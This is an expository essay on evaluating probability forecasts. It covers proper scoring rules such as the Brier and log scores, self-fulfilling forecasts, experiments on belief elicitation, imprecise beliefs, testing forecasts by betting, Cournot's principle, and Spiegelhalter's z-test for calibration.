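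More questions reduce the role of luck without removing the problem. An entrant who finishes tenth gets the same as one who finishes last, so it can be worth accepting a worse average score for a better chance of an exceptional one. The organisers could instead hold a lottery. With n entrants, they could give each of them a chance of

1/n + (average penalty of the others − own penalty)/n.

These chances add up to 1, and none is negative if the penalties are Brier scores. Each entrant's chance now falls in proportion to her own penalty, and she can't influence the others' penalties, so honesty gives her the best chance of winning. But the best forecaster often won't win.

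### Forecasts that change the event

So far the forecaster has had a belief p that doesn't depend on what she says. But if a well-known analyst announces that a bank is likely to fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. Suppose that the chance of failure is 0.2 + 0.6q when she publishes a forecast of q. If she says 0.5, the chance is 0.5, so her forecast is right in the sense that it matches the chance it produces. No other forecast does this. Yet her expected Brier score is

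0.2 + 0.2q − 0.2q²,

which is 0.25 at q = 0.5 and only 0.2 at q = 0 and q = 1. The one forecast that matches is the worst she can give. She does best to say either that failure is impossible or that it is certain, because both make the outcome easier to predict. The score gives her no reason to prefer the announcement that saves the bank.

Sometimes publishing a forecast changes the chance of the event so that no published number can be right. Suppose that people stay at home if a health agency puts the chance of an outbreak above 0.5, which reduces the chance to 0.1, and that otherwise the chance is 0.9. The agency can't publish a number that it will still believe after publishing it. If it only wants a good Brier score, it should say 0.5 or very slightly more, although it knows that the chance will then be 0.9 or 0.1 respectively. Scoring forecasts that stay sealed until the event is over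 avoids this problem, but then nobody can use them.

### What people do in the laboratory

Palfrey and Wang (2009), in *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games*, tested whether the choice of scoring rule affects what people report. Forty-eight Princeton students watched records of pairs of people playing a simple game and forecast whether a player would choose green or red in the next round. Each student made forecasts for 35 rounds under one of three scoring rules, which were the Brier score, the log score and a linear rule. The linear rule penalises a forecast in proportion to its distance from the outcome, which encourages exaggeration. All forecasts had to lie between 10 and 90 per cent.

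| | Linear | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 50 per cent, in points | 19.4 | 16.4 | 10.2 |
| Forecasts of exactly 10 or 90 per cent | 33.2% | 19.6% | 2.5% |
| Calibration slope | −0.17 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The calibration slope shows how much more often players chose green when the forecast for green was higher. It is 1 for perfectly calibrated forecasts and 0 for uninformative ones. As the theory predicts, the linear rule produced the most extreme forecasts, and they were uninformative. But only a third were at the limits, where risk-neutral students should have put nearly all of them. The two proper rules also produced quite different forecasts, although in theory both should reveal the same beliefs. Risk aversion may explain some of the difference, because a wrong forecast of 90 per cent earned 19 per cent of the maximum payment under the Brier score but led to a small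 loss under the log score.

Armantier and Treich tested their predictions in 2009 on 301 current and former students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. The students considered 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, with chances from 3 to 90 per cent, and chose from a table of payments based on the Brier score. They could earn up to 4,000 CFA francs, or about $9. Their reports were too close to one half, and more so in a group that could earn ten times as much, slightly more than a graduate's monthly starting salary. A bonus that depended on the event lowered reports for likely events, but by less than the theory predicted. Students who could bet on the event bet heavily when it was likely and gave lower forecasts for it, so they used the forecast as insurance to some extent.

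Risk aversion can't explain all the results. The students' reports were closer to one half when the chances were harder to work out, even if the true chance and the payments were the same. For example, "a sum between 2 and 6" and "a number between 1 and 25" both had a 25 per cent chance. Confusion or doubt therefore seems to explain some of the shift towards one half. This is also a problem for Offerman's correction, because its size will depend on which dice events the researcher uses to calculate it.

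In an earlier experiment, correcting for attitudes to risk barely changed the average report. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the quadratic scoring rule behaviorally incentive compatible?*, asked 21 people how likely it was that a series of tosses came from a trick coin, which repeated its previous result 70 per cent of the time, rather than a fair one. They measured attitudes to risk by having everyone choose between gambles. After they excluded three people whose choices were inconsistent, the average report was 60.8 per cent and the average corrected belief was 60.3. Each answer paid at most about 56 US cents, and people were paid for every answer, so good and bad luck could partly cancel out, whereas in Ouagadougou the whole payment depended on one event picked at random.

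The evidence on lottery payments conflicts. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020) told people the chance of an event and asked them to report it. When people had clear information about the incentives, more than 40 per cent of reports were wrong, and only 15 per cent of people were consistently truthful. Most people also didn't pick the best option when they simply chose between the incentives themselves. The errors again tended towards the middle.

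If someone thinks an event has a 5 per cent chance, saying 25 per cent instead lowers their overall chance of the prize by 4 percentage points. Exaggerating can still be tempting, because it raises the chance of the prize by 34 points if the event happens and lowers it by only 6 if it doesn't. Healy notes that every proper rule must have a similar imbalance, because it has to offset the low probability of the event.

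Healy and John Kagel looked for deliberate misreporting by having students answer in pairs and reading the messages they sent each other. Under the binarized rule, 96.6 per cent of individuals correctly stated the chance of drawing a red marble when 12 out of 20 were red. Of roughly 60 pairs under that rule, about ten experimented with the on-screen payment calculator, mostly on questions they found hard, but only one or two knowingly misreported their beliefs. A later online experiment with about 500 people also failed to reproduce the Pittsburgh team's result. Healy suggests that the original design may have caused that result. People answered with a slider, which may have made their answers inexact. The true chance changed on every screen and may have been too small to stand out, so the payment information could have distracted people from it.

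But honest answers don't show that the incentives work. Healy and Kagel also tried the linear rule, which rewards exaggeration. In the preliminary results, only one of more than 30 people mentioned that they should exaggerate, and their partner dismissed the idea. Healy writes, "I can't get people to lie!!!" If people are honest even under this rule, their honesty under a proper rule may have little to do with the rule.

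Comparisons with unincentivized reports also suggest that rewards for accuracy don't always improve estimates. In a second experiment, Sonnemans and Offerman asked people to estimate how much of a wheel of fortune was blue. They could watch up to 20 spins of each wheel, at about three seconds a spin. The 23 people whose payment depended on a Brier score watched no more spins overall and gave no better estimates than the 33 who received a flat fee. In Ouagadougou, students with a flat fee and imaginary payments gave less biased but noisier reports than those with real payments. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon report that the several incentive schemes they tested didn't always produce better data than simply asking people.

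These tasks were short, and the people doing them had little to gain by lying, unlike an umbrella seller or a tournament entrant. Sonnemans and Offerman still prefer to pay for accuracy, partly because people may neglect an unpaid question when another task competes for their attention.

### Beliefs that are a range

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a forecaster with poor data who thinks the chance of rain is between 50 and 70 per cent but has no view about where in that range it lies. Ideally, a scoring rule would give her a reason to report the range. In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no continuous, strictly proper rule can do this if the penalty is a single real number.

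The graph that illustrated Pruss's condition also helps here, with the penalty if it rains on one axis and the penalty if it stays dry on the other. Under the Brier score, the curve of exact probabilities bulges towards the corner where both penalties are zero. The rule has to put "0.5 to 0.7" somewhere on the graph:

- Beyond the curve, some exact probability has lower penalties whether or not it rains, so she would do better to report that instead.
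- On the zero side of the curve, someone with a certain exact belief would expect a lower penalty for reporting the range than for reporting that belief.
- On the curve itself, the range gets the same penalties as some exact probability, so she has no reason to prefer it.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane offered a substitute based on the Brier score, with a penalty in several parts. The forecaster compares two reports on the first part and looks at the next only to break a tie, as a dictionary orders words by first letter, then by second. Mathematicians call this ordering lexicographic. The argument above does not apply to this score because a penalty in several parts does not correspond to one point on the graph. It is strictly proper for people who judge each report by the highest penalty they might expect across their range.

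Joyce judges beliefs by their accuracy, and he also holds that a set of probabilities often represents a person's beliefs better than a single number does. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that he can't hold both views, because no strictly proper measure of accuracy exists for such sets.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues have since kept the ordinary scoring rules and asked which exact forecasts a person would accept. The answer depends on how she makes decisions. If she accepts any forecast that is best under at least one probability in her set, the forecasts she accepts are exactly the probabilities in that set, whichever strictly proper rule the researcher uses. If she rejects a forecast only when another is better under every probability in the set, she also accepts forecasts that fall in any gaps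 in it. But if she looks only at the worst case, she accepts a single number. Under the Brier score, this is the number in her range closest to one half, so she says 0.5 whether her range is 0.5 to 0.7 or 0.2 to 0.9. Even in the first two cases, the researcher has to find out every forecast she would accept, because the one she chooses reveals only one point in her range.

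## What can one outcome show about a stated probability?

One outcome can't logically refute a forecast strictly between 0 and 1, and neither can a long run of unlikely outcomes. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 on each of 100 independent days and they are all dry, that result had a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵³ by her own figures. Because that probability isn't zero, the dry days don't contradict her forecasts.

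De Finetti accepted this consequence. In late lectures that Berkovitz quotes, he said that "every possible result is possible", so no result could refute a probabilistic theory. But in a 1962 paper on whether it makes sense to speak of good probability appraisers, he readily admitted that comparing probabilities with actual events might influence his later judgement. In the same sentence, which Dawid quotes, he kept "the subjectivist idea that no fact can prove or disprove belief". Dawid and Galavotti (2009), in *De Finetti's Subjectivism, Objective Probability, and the Empirical Validation of Probability Assessments*, say that he opposed objectivism but not objectivity.

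An outcome may give people a reason to change their minds without proving anyone wrong. The strength of that reason depends on the forecast, and we can calculate it.

### A motive beforehand, a verdict afterwards

The obvious way to compare a forecast with an outcome is to score it. Dawid compares the two purposes of scoring to those of the penal code. Before the event, the prospect of a penalty motivates people to think carefully about their probabilities. After the event, the score rewards or punishes them for the probabilities they gave. He says these purposes are related but distinct, and gives the example of a rabid dog, presumably because people shoot the dog although no threat could have changed its behaviour.

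The theorems about strictly proper rules concern the first purpose. The two meteorologists both believed in rain to degree 0.7, but one said 0.2 to stand out. Both had a good reason to be honest, since given their belief, saying 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21 and saying 0.2 has one of 0.46, where lower is better. But if the day stays dry, the honest one gets 0.49 and the other gets 0.04, so the dishonest forecaster gets the better score that day even though the rule gave both the right motive.

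### Comparing two forecasts

Suppose Carl gives an event a probability of 0.6, Dana gives it 0.4, and it happens. Carl gave the outcome 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as much probability as Dana did. Statisticians call this factor the likelihood ratio. If the event hadn't happened, the ratio would have been 0.4/0.6, or 1.5 in Dana's favour.

A likelihood ratio of 1.5 is a reasonable amount to learn from one event, but it isn't proof. If a listener knows that either Carl or Dana has seen a reliable report, but not which, she might think each equally likely and be willing to adopt the probability of whoever has seen it. After the outcome, she uses Bayes' theorem and multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio. Her odds that Carl saw the report go from 1:1 to 1.5:1, so her probability rises from 50 to 60 per cent.

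If Carl and Dana keep giving 0.6 and 0.4 to similar independent events, each event that happens multiplies the ratio by 1.5 and each one that doesn't divides it by 1.5. The ratio first passes 100 when the events that happened outnumber the others by 12. If Carl's 0.6 is right, this difference grows by an average of 0.2 per event, so reaching 12 takes 60 events on average.

One outcome can be much stronger evidence when the forecasts are further apart. On the one dry day in ten, Ann had given rain a probability of 0.75 and Bea had given it 0.99, so they had given dry weather 0.25 and 0.01, a ratio of 25 in Ann's favour. When two people state the same probability, the ratio is 1 whatever happens, so the dry day couldn't distinguish the meteorologist from the man who drew his 70 per cent out of a hat.

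The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the difference between the two forecasters' log scores. Carl and Dana score 0.51 and 0.92, and the difference of 0.41 is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, 1.5. The Brier score ranks two forecasters the same way on any single yes-or-no event, but differences in Brier score don't translate directly into odds.

But comparing two forecasts can't show whether either was good. Carl may have beaten Dana and still been badly wrong. Comparing him with the best possible rival doesn't help either, because that rival is always someone who was certain of whatever happened. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, distinguishes relative assessments, for which scoring rules are well suited, from absolute ones, which judge a set of probabilities without a competitor.

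### Betting against a forecast

In *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), the statistician Glenn Shafer proposed a way to test a forecast on its own. He treats the forecaster's probabilities as prices, as de Finetti did. If she gives an event probability q, a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens costs £q, and a ticket that pays £1 if it doesn't costs £(1 − q). A sceptic has £1 to spend on these tickets and can't borrow more. The betting score is the factor by which the sceptic multiplies that £1, and a larger score is stronger evidence against the forecast.

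If the sceptic spends the whole £1 on the event, she gets 1/q tickets and ends with £1/q if it happens and nothing if it doesn't. If she spends it all on the opposite, she ends with £1/(1 − q) if the event doesn't happen and nothing if it does. However she spends the money, she can't end with more than £1/q if the event happens or £1/(1 − q) if it doesn't.

| Forecast q | Largest factor if the event happens | Largest factor if it doesn't |
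|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.05 |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 3.33 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 100 |

Shafer suggests that multiplying the money by 5 might merit attention, and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. A single outcome cannot multiply the money by 5 if the forecast was strictly between 0.2 and 0.8. For example, a dry day after a 0.7 forecast of rain multiplies it by at most 3.33. Before the American election of 2016, most analysts gave odds at which a bet on Trump would have multiplied the stake by between 3.3 and 20, so the result was weak evidence against the most cautious of them and fairly strong evidence against the most confident.

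The sceptic can also split her money, spending a share b on the event and the rest on its opposite. For each £1 she spends, she ends with £b/q if the event happens and £(1 − b)/(1 − q) if it doesn't. These multiples are the likelihood ratios between a rival forecast of b and the forecast q, so every bet implies a rival forecast, even if the sceptic chose it without a forecast in mind. For example, if she believes 0.6 and wants to test Dana's 0.4, she can spend 60p on the event and 40p against it. She will finish with £1.50 if it happens and about 67p if it doesn't.

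The sceptic maximises the expected logarithm of her final sum by dividing the money according to her own belief, because the log score is strictly proper. Maximising the logarithm makes sense if she plans to bet again with whatever she has left, since the factors from successive bets multiply.

Other statisticians call a betting score an e-value or a Bayes factor. Vovk (2020), in *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"*, notes that betting scores and Bayes factors are essentially the same when the hypothesis gives a definite probability to everything, as a forecast does, but not in general.

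### Why a large factor counts as evidence

By the forecaster's own figures, the sceptic's expected final sum is

q × b/q + (1 − q) × (1 − b)/(1 − q) = b + (1 − b) = 1.

The sceptic can't end with less than nothing. So if she had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ending with £20 or more, that possibility alone would contribute more than £1 to the expected sum, and nothing could bring the total back down to £1. In general, the forecaster must believe that

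the probability of multiplying the money by k or more ≤ 1/k.

This is Markov's inequality. It makes the bet a test, because a sceptic who turns £1 into £20 has done something the forecaster considered at most 5 per cent likely. For a bet on one event, this only means that the event had a low probability. But the inequality also covers a complicated bet on the exact amount of rain, or a series of bets over a year, where the probabilities may be hard to work out.

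De Finetti came to distrust bets because they give the forecaster an opponent to outwit. That matters less here, because the sceptic can use play money and the forecaster needn't lose anything. Shafer writes that he bets "merely to make a point", so it doesn't matter how much anyone values the winnings. *Axioms for validity* (2026) describes the test in terms of the bets a bookmaker with the stated beliefs would accept, and has to assume the bookmaker is risk-neutral to get the same result. Shafer also likes the language of betting because everyone knows that a gambler can win by luck.

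The sceptic must choose the bet before the outcome. Afterwards, anybody can point to the bet that would have won, which pays 1/q if the event happened and 1/(1 − q) if it didn't. By the forecaster's figures, the expected value of this imaginary bet is

q × 1/q + (1 − q) × 1/(1 − q) = 2.

So a sceptic who bets with hindsight appears, on average, to double her money against a perfectly good forecast, or to multiply it by ten in a ten-horse race.

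The same mistake is harder to spot when the forecast is for a quantity. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for every possible amount of rain, and 31 millimetres fall. She had given 31 millimetres or more a probability of 5 per cent, which statisticians call the p-value of the result. A bet on "31 millimetres or more" would have returned 20 times its stake, but nobody would have chosen 31 in advance. Shafer calls it cheating to count this as a score of 20. He suggests using 1/√(p-value) − 1 instead, which gives about 3.5 here and has an expected value of 1, like a real bet. Many other formulas would do, and he prefers this one only because it is easy to remember.

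### The principle that very improbable events don't happen

Some mathematicians have gone further, holding that an improbable event can refute a probability. In 1843 the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot argued that probability theory connects to the world only through events with extremely small probabilities, because we can be practically certain that they won't happen. According to *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016), Borel called this "The Single Law of Chance". It is now called Cournot's principle. On this view, a forecaster who gives an event one chance in a million has made a definite prediction that it won't happen, and the prediction is wrong if it does.

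*External observer reflections on QBism* (2015) reports that the mathematician Maurice Fréchet distinguished two forms of the principle. The weak form says that events of small probability seldom happen, and the strong form says that they don't happen. Only the strong form lets us judge a forecast by one outcome. Kolmogorov held the strong form, writing that if an event has a very small probability, one can be practically certain that it won't occur when the experiment is carried out only once.

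Taken literally, the strong form is false. If someone tosses a fair coin 100 times, every possible sequence of heads and tails has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, yet one of them must occur. *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* therefore states the principle for an event "singled out in advance", the same condition that applies to the sceptic's bet. If someone writes down a sequence before the tosses and the coin then produces it, people will rightly suspect a trick.

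It is also unclear how small a probability has to be before a single outcome counts against the forecast. Shafer (2026), in *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking*, describes how much the answers have varied. In 1826 Joseph Fourier treated it as certain that an error would not exceed a given limit, though his theory gave it about 1 chance in 45,000 of doing so. Siméon-Denis Poisson used a threshold of about 1 in 200, and in the twentieth century R. A. Fisher made 1 in 20 popular. If an event forecast at 99 per cent does not happen, that outcome had a stated probability of 1 in 100, which is small enough to count against the forecast by Fisher's threshold but not by Poisson's.

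Karl Popper made the principle into a rule for rejecting hypotheses. He thought a scientific theory must forbid something, so that scientists can reject it if the forbidden thing happens. As Dawid explains, this is awkward for the theory that a coin is fair, which forbids no sequence of heads and tails. Popper's solution was to treat rejection as a decision. Scientists agree to discard a hypothesis when they observe something it makes extremely improbable, while admitting that the hypothesis could still be true. He also wanted them to be able to reproduce the observation, so one surprising outcome would normally be a reason to look for more.

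A small probability isn't always evidence against a forecast, even if it is a reason for suspicion. Shafer gives an example with two bell-shaped forecasts for a quantity, one centred on 0 and the other on 37, both with a standard deviation of 10. The result is 16.5. The first forecast gave a result that high or higher a probability of just under 5 per cent, so by Fisher's standard we should reject it. But the result is about twice as likely under the first forecast as under the second. If those are the only two forecasts anyone takes seriously, the result supports the first.

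### The subjectivist reply

A subjectivist can say that Cournot's principle only exaggerates what a small probability already means. Someone who gives an event one chance in a million is already almost certain that it won't happen, and if it does, she will be very surprised. What she should think next depends on her other beliefs.

Suppose an engineer has a model that gives a dam a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing this year. She is 98 per cent sure that the model is sound, and if it isn't, she would put the chance at 1 in 10. Her own probability of failure is then

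0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.00298.

The dam fails. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the model is unsound rises from 2 per cent to 0.002/0.00298, or about 67 per cent. She has largely lost faith in the model without applying a rejection rule or deciding that her earlier belief was a mistake.

This works because she had left some room for doubt. If she had been completely sure of the model, Bayes' theorem would never have led her to question it, however many dams failed. De Finetti had an answer to this too. Berkovitz explains that he distinguished between updating an opinion, which applies the same opinion to new information, and revising it because one had been careless or overlooked something. He thought that people need to do both, and said, "There is nothing of which one cannot repent!" He also accepted that people may replace a probabilistic theory that does badly with a more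 promising one, but he denied that they had refuted the old one.

In practice, then, de Finetti and Popper would often abandon the same theories. They differ in what they can say to someone who refuses to. An engineer who sticks with her model after three dams fail can still be coherent, and de Finetti can only tell her that she is judging badly. Popper can tell her that she has broken a rule, provided that she agreed to the rule and a threshold beforehand, but choosing the threshold is also a matter of judgement.

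### Picking out the surprising cases

People often hear about a forecast only because it went wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 5 per cent to each of 1,000 independent events, and that she is honest and as well informed as anyone could be. About 50 of the events will happen, give or take 7. A critic who writes only about those can cite about 50 cases in which a bet against her, at her stated odds, would have returned 20 times the stake. Even with only 14 such forecasts, there is a slightly better than even chance that at least one of the events will happen.

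The critic mistakenly counts only the winning stakes. If he had put £1 on each of the 1,000 events, he would have spent £1,000 and got back 50 × £20 = £1,000, for a betting score of 1. Shafer does the same calculation for a scientist who tests 20 chemicals and finds an effect at the 5 per cent level only with the last. She has in effect staked $20 and got back $20.

Separate stakes are a weak test, however. If 80 of the 1,000 events had happened, far more than luck would explain, the critic would have turned £1,000 into only £1,600. If he had instead started with £1 and bet all his money each time, with 8 per cent on the event and 92 per cent against it, he would have finished with about £3,200. Shafer points out that the critic doesn't need a complete plan. He can skip forecasts, change his mind and follow hunches, as long as he makes each bet before the outcome and never risks more than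 he has left.

Statisticians have long known about the problem of selection. Shafer describes a case from 1922, when the British civil servant William Beveridge presented evidence of regular cycles in rainfall and wheat prices. Under the usual test, due to the physicist Arthur Schuster, luck alone had about a 5 per cent chance of making any one cycle look at least three times as strong as expected. But with 20 independent cycles, the chance of finding at least one that strong is about 64 per cent. Gilbert Walker, a physicist who worked as a meteorologist in India, objected that Beveridge had to allow for this. When Walker did so himself, he found the cycles unconvincing. Beveridge accepted the principle, but he adjusted Walker's assumptions and kept his own conclusions.

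As that dispute suggests, correcting for selection afterwards can be hard because people may disagree about how large the search was. The problem is smaller when everybody would have chosen the same event beforehand. People would have examined forecasts of the 2016 presidential election whoever won, so the factors of 3.3 to 20 need little correction.

### Judging the method

Höltgen asks whether a prediction of 0.6 is better than one of 0.4 if the event happens. He agrees that a scoring rule can put a number on the feeling that it is, as the Brier score does with penalties of 0.16 and 0.36. But he denies that we can validate forecasts by adding up such comparisons one at a time. On his account, every probability comes from a method, so we want to know whether that method will be useful for the events we care about. To find out, we have to check whether its predictions for a whole set of events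 match the number that happen. If they have matched in the past, and the next case is similar, we have some reason to rely on the next prediction.

He takes the same view of decisions. He would judge the person carrying the umbrella by their policy of taking one whenever the forecast probability of rain is above 0.25, not by one dry day.

This fits the betting scores well for forecasts in the middle of the scale, where one outcome is weak evidence, but less well for forecasts near the ends. If a method gives an event 1 chance in 1,000 and the event happens, a sceptic who bet on it has multiplied her money by 1,000, and it seems reasonable to doubt the method without waiting for a long record. Höltgen partly allows for this, noting that a single prediction close to 0 or 1 can be approximately calibrated by itself.

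Even then, the outcome can't show which part of the method was at fault. The engineer's figure of 1 in 1,000 might have come from a bad model of the dam, or from a good model given a wrong measurement of the water level. She would have to inspect the dam and the calculations to find out.

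## Can a forecast be checked against the score it leads one to expect?

Anyone who states a probability also implies what score they should expect. For example, a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.7 should expect an average Brier score of 0.21. If she makes many such forecasts and averages 0.35, something is probably wrong with her probabilities. We can check this without a rival forecaster or a true probability of rain, which de Finetti thought didn't exist.

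A forecast's own expected score is the average penalty it should receive if we take its stated probability at face value. For the Brier score this is q(1 − q). The actual score differs from it by

(x − q)² − q(1 − q) = (x − q)(1 − 2q).

This follows from multiplying out both sides and using x² = x, which holds because x is either 0 or 1. Under the forecast's own probability, x − q has an expected value of 0 and a variance of q(1 − q), and 1 − 2q is a fixed number. So the difference has an expected value of 0 and a variance of (1 − 2q)²q(1 − q).

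| Forecast q | Own expected score | Difference if the event happens | Difference if it doesn't | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | −0.08 | +0.12 | 0.098 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.12 | +0.28 | 0.183 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | −0.08 | +0.72 | 0.240 |

When a dry day follows a 0.7 forecast of rain, the score is 0.28 worse than expected, or about one and a half standard deviations. The outcome is the same number of standard deviations from the forecast, because converting to scores multiplies both the miss and the standard deviation by the size of 1 − 2q. So for a single forecast, the score adds nothing to a comparison of the forecast q with the outcome x.

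For a forecast of 0.5, the check even loses information. The score is 0.25 whatever happens, so the difference between the actual and expected scores is always zero and the check can't fail. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes someone who makes this forecast as a forecaster for whom luck doesn't exist. She could say 0.5 every day for a year in which it rained every day and still get exactly the score she expected.

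The log score has the same blind point. There the difference between the actual and expected scores is

(x − q) log((1 − q)/q),

which is also zero at 0.5. Both formulas come from the recipe for proper rules, S(x, q) = H(q) + (x − q)H′(q). The first term is the own expected score and the second is the difference, so the check is blind wherever the arch H is flat. For symmetric rules, that is at 0.5. Other rules are blind elsewhere. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, suggest the Beta(2,8) weights for medical decisions where missing a disease usually costs more than treating a healthy person. Under that rule a forecast of about 0.3 gets almost the same score whatever happens.

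### Adding up many forecasts

Spiegelhalter (1986), in *Probabilistic prediction in patient management and clinical trials*, turned the comparison into a test for a whole set of forecasts. Add up the differences, and divide the total by its standard deviation:

z = Σ(x − q)(1 − 2q) / √(Σ(1 − 2q)²q(1 − q)),

where Σ means a sum over all the forecasts. If the stated probabilities are right and the outcomes are independent, z has an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With many forecasts it also follows the bell curve closely, and then it lies outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5 per cent of the time. calzone's *Spiegelhalter’s Z-test*, a guide to a software package, reports a simulation of 10,000 sets of 1,000 forecasts whose probabilities were right. The test wrongly rejected 4.9 per cent of them.

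The bell curve is a poor approximation when forecasts are few or extreme. A single miss after a forecast of 0.99 gives a z of about 10. A z that large is practically impossible under the bell curve, but the forecast implied a 1 in 100 chance of a miss.

Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, recalls how Fisher interpreted a test that rejects a hypothesis, which here is that the stated probabilities are right. Either the hypothesis is false or something improbable has happened. Since we can largely discount the second possibility, we have evidence that the hypothesis is false.

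A positive z means that the forecasts scored worse than expected, usually because they were too close to 0 or 1. A negative z means that they scored better than expected, usually because they were too close to one half. If all the forecasts were above one half, a positive z suggests that the probabilities were too high. For a disease that most people don't get, most forecasts are below one half, and a positive z suggests that they were too low. People sometimes misread the sign, as when *Using Machine Learning to Evaluate the Value of Genetic Liabilities*, a study of high blood pressure, takes a positive z to mean that the predicted probabilities were too high.

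### Fourteen forecasts

Dawid gives a small example with fourteen forecasts, which we can group by the stated probability.

| Forecast | Times stated | Times the event happened | Total Brier score | Expected total | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.115 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.101 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.029 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
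| 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.038 |
| All | 14 | 7 | 2.77 | 3.13 | 0.283 |

The forecaster scored 2.77 and should have expected 3.13. (Dawid's slides give the total as 2.764, because they use rounded frequencies.) The standard deviation is √0.283, or about 0.53, so

z = (2.77 − 3.13)/0.53 ≈ −0.68.

The score was slightly better than expected, but luck would often produce a difference this large. On the bell curve, about half of all results are at least this far from the expected score.

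This is weak support for the forecasts, because there are only fourteen of them. The forecaster would have failed the test only with a total above about 4.17 or below about 2.09. An encyclopedia page that Dawid reproduces on his slides similarly comments that such small numbers can hardly give strong evidence against the forecasts. The test also ignores the largest gap in the table. Both events with a forecast of 0.5 happened, but together they would have added 0.50 to the total whether or not they happened.

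### When the outcomes depend on each other

The formula for z adds up the variances of the separate forecasts, which is correct if the outcomes are independent. Suppose instead that a forecaster correctly gives rain a probability of 0.9 in each of 100 towns, and that one storm will either hit them all or miss them all. If the storm hits, z is −3.3, and if it misses, z is 30. She fails the test either way, because the formula gives the total score a standard deviation of 2.4 when it is really 24.

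Forecasts made one after another are less of a problem, even if the weather on one day affects the next. If the forecaster knows all the earlier outcomes when she states each probability q, then by her own figures the next error x − q has an expected value of zero, whatever has happened so far. Otherwise, she should have stated a different q. The product of an earlier error and a later one therefore also has an expected value of zero, so the variances add up. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, explain that Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid used this argument in 1993 to prove that, under some technical conditions, z still follows the bell curve in long sequences.

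This doesn't help with the 100 towns, where she makes all the forecasts before learning any of the outcomes. It also doesn't cover a forecaster who says every morning whether it will rain in the next seven days, because the next morning's forecast covers six of the same days.

Another reason the sequential version suits de Finetti better is that a subjectivist can use it without believing in actual probabilities. As Lai and colleagues describe it, Spiegelhalter's hypothesis is that every stated probability equals the actual probability of the event. Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid ask only whether the outcomes look like ones that the forecaster's own probabilities would produce.

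They also allow weights other than 1 − 2q, as long as each forecast's weight is fixed before its outcome. With a weight of 1 throughout, the test compares the number of events that happened with the number the forecasts implied. If the weights are based on a rival forecast that uses no extra information, a large result counts in favour of the rival. The weights are similar to the sceptic's bets, which also have to come before the outcome.

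### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose that events given a probability of 0.9 actually happen 80 per cent of the time. Each forecast then scores (0.8 − 0.9)(1 − 1.8) = 0.08 worse than expected on average, and its standard deviation by the forecaster's own figures is 0.24. After n forecasts the average value of z is

0.08n/(0.24√n) = √n/3,

which reaches 2 after 36 forecasts. But z varies around its average, so 36 forecasts give only about a 43 per cent chance of catching the mistake at the usual threshold. For a 90 per cent chance we need about 120.

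Comparing a forecaster with a better one would take longer than comparing her with her own expected score. MacKay considers someone who is wrong by 0.1 about events with a probability of 0.5. If she says 0.6, her average Brier score is 0.26, while a rival who knows the right probability always scores 0.25. Her score on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so she has a 16 per cent chance of beating the rival after 100 questions and a 2 per cent chance after 400. Her own expected score is 0.24. Her average is 0.02 worse than that, twice the gap to her rival, and after 96 forecasts this difference averages two standard deviations.

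The reason is that an overconfident forecaster expects a better score than the rival but gets a worse one on average. If p is the right probability and q is her forecast, she scores worse than the rival by an average of (p − q)², which is tiny when the error is small. She scores worse than she expected by an average of (p − q)(1 − 2q), which shrinks only in proportion to the error. In the example with 0.9 and 80 per cent, the two deficits are 0.01 and 0.08.

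This sensitivity becomes a nuisance in very long records. Hardly anybody would care if events given a probability of 0.9 happened 89 per cent of the time, but z would average 2 after 3,600 forecasts and 10 after 90,000. Lai and colleagues therefore call the test's standard of perfect prediction unrealistic. With enough forecasts, we should expect every forecaster to fail, and failing is then little evidence of how good the forecasts are. They prefer to estimate the size of a difference, with a margin of error. For rain forecasts in Queens, New York, from June 2007 to March 2009, they found that forecasting two days ahead instead of one made the Brier score worse by 0.021, plus or minus 0.010.

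### Scores that are too good

Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 on each of 100 days, and it rains on all of them. Her average Brier score is 0.09, much better than the 0.21 she should have expected. Yet z is about −6.5, so she fails the test badly, because her forecasts implied about 30 dry days and there were none.

She fails the test even though a lower Brier score is better. The test checks whether her 70 per cent was right, and on those days she should have said something much closer to 100. Such mistakes can do harm. If a surgeon tells patients that they have a 70 per cent chance of surviving an operation that everybody survives, some will refuse it.

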